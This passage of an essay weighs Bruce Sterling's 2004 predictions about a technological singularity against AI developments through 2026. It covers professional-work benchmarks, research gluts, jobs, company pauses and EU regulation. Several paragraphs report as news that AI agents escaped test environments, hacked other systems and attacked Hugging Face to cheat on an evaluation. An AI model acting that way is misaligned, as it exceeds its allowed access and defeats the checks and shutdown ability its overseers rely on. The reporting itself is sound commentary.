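But the same models can fall short at professional work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tried six recent ones on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Measured against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This was one employer with demanding standards, and two Claude models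 did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Still, most of these are failures of judgement, and the part of the 2012 essay about critical judgement has aged much better than the part about the Bridlebot.

One reason models do better at proofs than at office work is that a computer can check a proof. A model can therefore make many attempts, both in training and afterwards, and learn which ones succeed. No program can reliably check whether a research report has picked out the most interesting result. Sterling's claim that machines could not create has failed, but it is unclear whether they will acquire good judgement. Until machines do, they won't meet Vinge's definition, which requires superiority in every respect.

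### Self-awareness

The 2013 sentence about self-awareness is harder to judge because the term has at least two meanings. In a practical sense, a system is self-aware if it keeps track of facts about itself, such as what it is and which questions it is likely to get wrong. Sterling was roughly right in this sense when he wrote, at a time when Siri was the most famous talking machine. Today's models can do some of this, though unreliably, so the sentence would no longer be true.

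Sterling put "self-aware" in quotation marks, though, and probably meant the machine of science fiction, which has an inner life and knows it. Nobody has a test for that. A chatbot has learned from so much human writing about feelings that it could describe its own convincingly whether or not it had any. Its denials are also weak evidence, because a company can train a model to give them. Researchers disagree about what makes a brain conscious, so they can't measure how much closer to consciousness machines have come since the 1960s. The claim is therefore unresolved, and may still be in 2030, when Vinge's window ends.

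Sterling had good reason to bring up consciousness, because Vinge's 1993 paper describes computers that are "awake" as well as superhumanly intelligent. But Vinge's argument requires only machines that can design better machines. They could bring about a singularity even if, like the wheelchair in Sterling's story, they had no inner life.

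## The claim that any singularity would be messy, ordinary and possible to slow

Sterling thought a singularity unlikely, but in 2004 he also asked what life would be like if one came. Vinge had more or less ruled the question out, since he thought nobody could picture life after a singularity. According to Brand's summary, Sterling thought a few predictions were still safe. The people living then wouldn't feel that they were "post" anything, and they would find most things banal. Several singularities would happen on different schedules, and more would keep coming. It would all be messy, and everyone would still die.

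The forecast of boredom assumes that people would still exist after a singularity. Vinge didn't take that for granted, and he wasn't enthusiastic about the prospect of one.

### The bomb, the drug and the virus

Sterling supported the forecast with three precedents. The atomic bomb arrived suddenly, changed the world and raised hopes of a new era. LSD felt world-changing to the people who took it. Computer viruses multiplied exponentially across networks. Each had a feature that believers expect of a singularity, and each time history carried on. By 2004 LSD was "pretty much gone", and nuclear technology, which had not proved benign, had become one of humanity's many tools and problems.

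Brand doesn't record what Sterling thought had happened to the viruses, but exponential growth can't last in a finite network. If a virus starts on one machine and doubles every hour, it reaches a million machines in about twenty hours. On a network of two million machines, it can't fully double again.

The precedents show that suddenness, strong feelings and exponential growth can occur without ending history. But none of them could create a more capable successor, which was the feature that mattered most to Vinge. An atomic bomb can't design a better bomb, and LSD didn't make people better chemists. The bomb is also an uncomfortable example of things turning out all right, because governments have worked hard for eighty years to avoid using it.

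Sterling returned to the subject of LSD on 12 January 2026, in Sterling and Lebkowsky's *State of the World 2026*. Professionals whose judgement he respected had been telling him things about Claude Code such as "I have godlike powers now." He said it reminded him of the Acid Tests, the LSD parties that the novelist Ken Kesey threw in 1960s California. He wrote that he wouldn't believe the acid was godlike, but "I'm ready to believe that it's like acid." He also changed Timothy Leary's slogan "turn on, tune in, drop out" to "Log on, Lean In, Slop Out".

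Sterling's comparison with acid is probably fair as a description of the mood, since people who feel godlike are poor judges of what they have made. But other people can run a program and see whether it works, which they can't do with an acid trip. Three hours before Sterling's post, another member of the WELL, Brian Slesinsky, had described waking early with an idea and spending the morning with an AI assistant, trying to make copying to the clipboard work on a tablet. The assistant's claims to have found the problem were repeatedly wrong, but eventually the copying worked. His account is much closer to Sterling's forecast of banality than to an acid trip. The comparison also fails if Sterling meant that the tools would fade as LSD did, since businesses were paying far more for them by the end of the year.

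### Wonders become routine

Even Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects a singularity to feel much as Sterling said it would. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He gives the example of people who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

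Altman attributes the gentleness to exponential progress, which he wrote "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He is right about exponentials. If something doubles every year, starting from very little, each year adds about as much as all the earlier years together. In any year, then, the past looks flat and the future looks steep, so no date is special. But a curve without a special date has no singularity in the mathematical sense, so Altman is using Vinge's word for growth that lacks the break Vinge meant by it.

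His essay also gives reasons to doubt that the curve will stay smooth. It describes AI that speeds up AI research, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and robots that might one day build more robots. If these processes became self-sustaining, he wrote, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". Each doubling could then take less time, as in the example where progress depends on the square of intelligence, and life might not stay gentle for long.

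Altman and Sterling draw opposite conclusions from the same picture. Altman thinks people can adapt to almost anything, so even the loss of "whole classes of jobs" is bearable in a world that is getting richer so fast. He wants researchers to solve the alignment problem, getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, before superintelligence becomes cheap and widely available. But he ends by hoping to scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Sterling thought that if life would go on after a singularity, people should keep planning for it, and might decide to slow the singularity down. Altman's inference is weaker, because people also get used to bad conditions. He also has an interest in keeping the public calm, since he heads a company that sells the technology.

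In July 2026, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk also declared a singularity. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He said the models had crossed a boundary, but they were pursuing a task that people had set, they couldn't sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

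Unlike Jackson's test, Vinge's requires machines to surpass people in every respect, which they don't yet. So Sterling's forecast about life after a singularity hasn't been tested yet, however normal life feels now. That forecast also undermines one of his other arguments. In 2004 he treated the fact that the world was still intelligible as evidence against the singularity. But if people inside a singularity would find most things banal, feeling that life is normal is poor evidence that they aren't in one.

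Sterling's point about different schedules looks stronger. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) writes that AI is already close at hand for mathematicians but has yet to arrive for biologists and chemists. A computer can check a proof, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate mostly some chemistry experiments, and that anything involving animals is much harder. If progress towards a singularity continues like this, it will reach different professions years apart. But the gap might close quickly if machines became good enough at designing laboratories.

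### A glut of technical riches

Sterling said that Vinge's phrase for a world without superhuman intelligence, "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", already described his own time. The fair test of this claim is whether technology produces valuable things faster than people can check them, learn from them or use them. Generative AI has made that much easier to judge than it was in 2004.

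Slop is the most visible glut. In Sterling and Lebkowsky's *State of the World 2025* (2025), Sterling admitted that before the 2020s he had never expected people to regard the output of advanced AI as slop. He blamed commerce rather than the technology, calling slop "a business practice", and he knew of people who made money from it but nobody who was proud of it. He read a lot of machine translation, which he said sometimes made things up but never turned a text into slop, and he noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had won a Nobel Prize for work that wasn't slop. He thought the worst slop was spam meant to attract web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines.

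This is mostly right, but people also produce slop without a commercial motive. Two posts later, Lebkowsky pasted in a reply from his AI assistant that praised Sterling's "compelling encapsulation" and then restated his point at greater length. Nobody was selling anything, but the text was so easy to produce that he posted it anyway.

STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, is a better test, because slop isn't riches. Its committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem or why anyone cares about it. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2025 and 2026 conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more without new rules. The committee limited authors to five papers each and required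 a video of an author explaining each paper, but STOC still received 1,665 submissions.

Other conferences have the same problem. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years. These totals don't show how many papers are good, or how many authors understood their own work. But a correct proof of something important is a clear example of unabsorbed technical riches when its own author can't explain it.

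Laboratory science shows a milder version. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is at least an hour and three quarters of checking, which still leaves a good deal of time saved. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented.

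A longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a scientist with more good ideas than time to pursue them is better off than one with none. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But those scientists had enrolled in an OpenAI plan for researchers, and their expectations don't show that AI has led to discoveries. Google DeepMind also sells AI, and its *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest of the urgent questions for policymakers and science funders.

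Sterling's remark has held up as a description, and it fits 2026 better than it fitted 2004. The word "never", which was Vinge's, is doubtful. People may take decades to absorb the glut, or AI may absorb it for them. STOC already lets reviewers use language models to check papers. If machines come to both write and understand the proofs, that would be a step towards Vinge's singularity, not an alternative to it.

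### Thinking as factory work

Brand doesn't explain in his summary what Sterling meant by saying he worried about human cognition becoming industrialised. Sterling probably meant that machines would do thinking in bulk, as they now do weaving, and people would mind the machines.

Programming has gone furthest in this direction, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In Sterling and Lebkowsky's 2026 conversation, Slesinsky described the effect on one hobbyist. His AI helpers finished each task and came back for another, and it was tempting to keep them busy. The complaint, which a mill worker in 1830 could also have made about a loom, was that "you end up working at their pace, not yours".

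Sterling himself had stopped using the word by then. About four hours after Slesinsky's post, he wrote that industrialisation was a past historical condition and "not what's going on nowadays". He was thinking of design schools, many of which were collapsing. He imagined programmers who could ship a product in ten days and then had to concentrate on getting people to "voluntarily like slop". A factory that can make anything cheaply has the same problem, because it still has to find people who want what it makes.

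The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Axios (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and according to the study, AI is a possible cause.

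AI is only a possible cause. The decline began less than six months after ChatGPT came out, long before AI agents could do much office work. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either would also lead employers to stop hiring without firing anyone. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. AI may well explain more of the gap in 2026 than it did in 2023, but the totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

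Sterling's worry has therefore proved justified, at least about programming. It is still unclear whether industrialised thinking will leave fewer people with work. Altman points out that people found new jobs after the industrial revolution, but those jobs often depended on thinking, which machines couldn't do at the time.

### Three ways to slow it down

In the MetaFilter discussion *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), a listener posting as lodurr thought the key point of Sterling's talk was that a singularity can happen only if many people and institutions let it. Sterling suggested three ways they might not.

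One of the ways Sterling described to slow a singularity was a "Relinquishment Nobel", in which scientists would give the most prestige to the most responsible restraint instead of the most dangerous new work. This hasn't happened. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 chemistry prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and Geoffrey Hinton shared that year's physics prize for his work on neural networks rather than his warnings about them.

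Companies have occasionally shown restraint without a prize. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Lodurr had remarked in 2004 that no good designer of industrial machinery would forget the kill switch, and OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

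The pauses show that a leading company can stop, which some people doubted. But OpenAI paused to make repairs and resumed work once it had made them. If the computation used for the largest models grows fivefold a year, it grows about 5% in eleven days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, and a prize would have to be very grand to make up for that.

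Sterling next suggested letting commerce destroy the prestige of science. Scientists would be reduced to mercenaries, "put-upon Dilberts and top-secret mandarins" (Dilbert is a comic-strip engineer with a foolish boss). He admitted that this would still be dangerous. Presumably he thought talented people would lose interest in a field once it became just another office job.

Sterling was wrong in 2004 about the effect of commerce. The secrecy he predicted arrived, but commerce sped AI up by paying for the chips, and it didn't destroy the prestige. AI companies now publish proofs to show off their models, and Hall notes that mathematicians have accused them of scooping academics. As for the Dilberts, Slesinsky joked in Sterling and Lebkowsky's conversation that AI had promoted him from hobbyist programmer to "pointy-haired boss", the manager in the Dilbert comic strip. Sterling seemed to have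 noticed the change by January 2026, when he complained that American speculation about science had turned into speculation on the stock market. Visions of the future raise money, which pays for more of the technology.

Governments can regulate commercial technology, which matters for Sterling's last suggestion, a crackdown. He imagined that a singularity technology might destroy a few cities, and that the survivors would accept world government, intense surveillance and the arrest of suspect technologists. "Into the steel cage, Mr. Singularity," he said. He also suggested that benevolent non-governmental organisations could impose control more gently.

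Governments have begun to act even though no cities have been levelled. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law, which would leave the most dangerous stage of the work the least regulated.

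On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, air pollution and water. Sterling had said in 2004 that computer networks were accelerating while water networks were not, and water is now one of the reasons people vote against data centres. But a town can only send a data centre elsewhere, and nobody has shown that the votes have slowed AI as a whole.

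It remains open whether people could slow a singularity. They have several ways of doing it, but so far they have used them only for days at a time or in individual towns.

### Who would be rounded up

Sterling sorted people's reactions to the singularity into five kinds. Most people didn't know about it and didn't care. Some were transhumanists who looked forward to becoming superhuman. Others waited passively for what he called the Rapture of the Nerds. A dwindling number were terrified, and he thought them too fashionable to stay scared of the same apocalypse for long. The last group was the resistance, whose model was Bill Joy, the computer scientist who argued in 2000 for relinquishing some lines of research. Sterling counted himself a fellow traveller of the resistance.

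Sterling was wrong about the terrified, because twenty-two years later more people fear the same apocalypse. The groups have also become harder to tell apart. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because it had dropped its commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want technology to develop as fast as possible.

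The believers have changed most. In 2004 Sterling compared them to the writers of computer viruses, who were passionate, loosely organised and basically gentle, and Brand's summary adds in brackets that they would be "easily rounded up". That fairly described some mailing lists, but some of the believers now run companies with lawyers, lobbyists and millions of customers.

In one respect they would be easier to round up than before, since every government knows where their offices and data centres are. But they are protected by how many people now depend on their products or own their shares. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, or roughly eleven days' sales.
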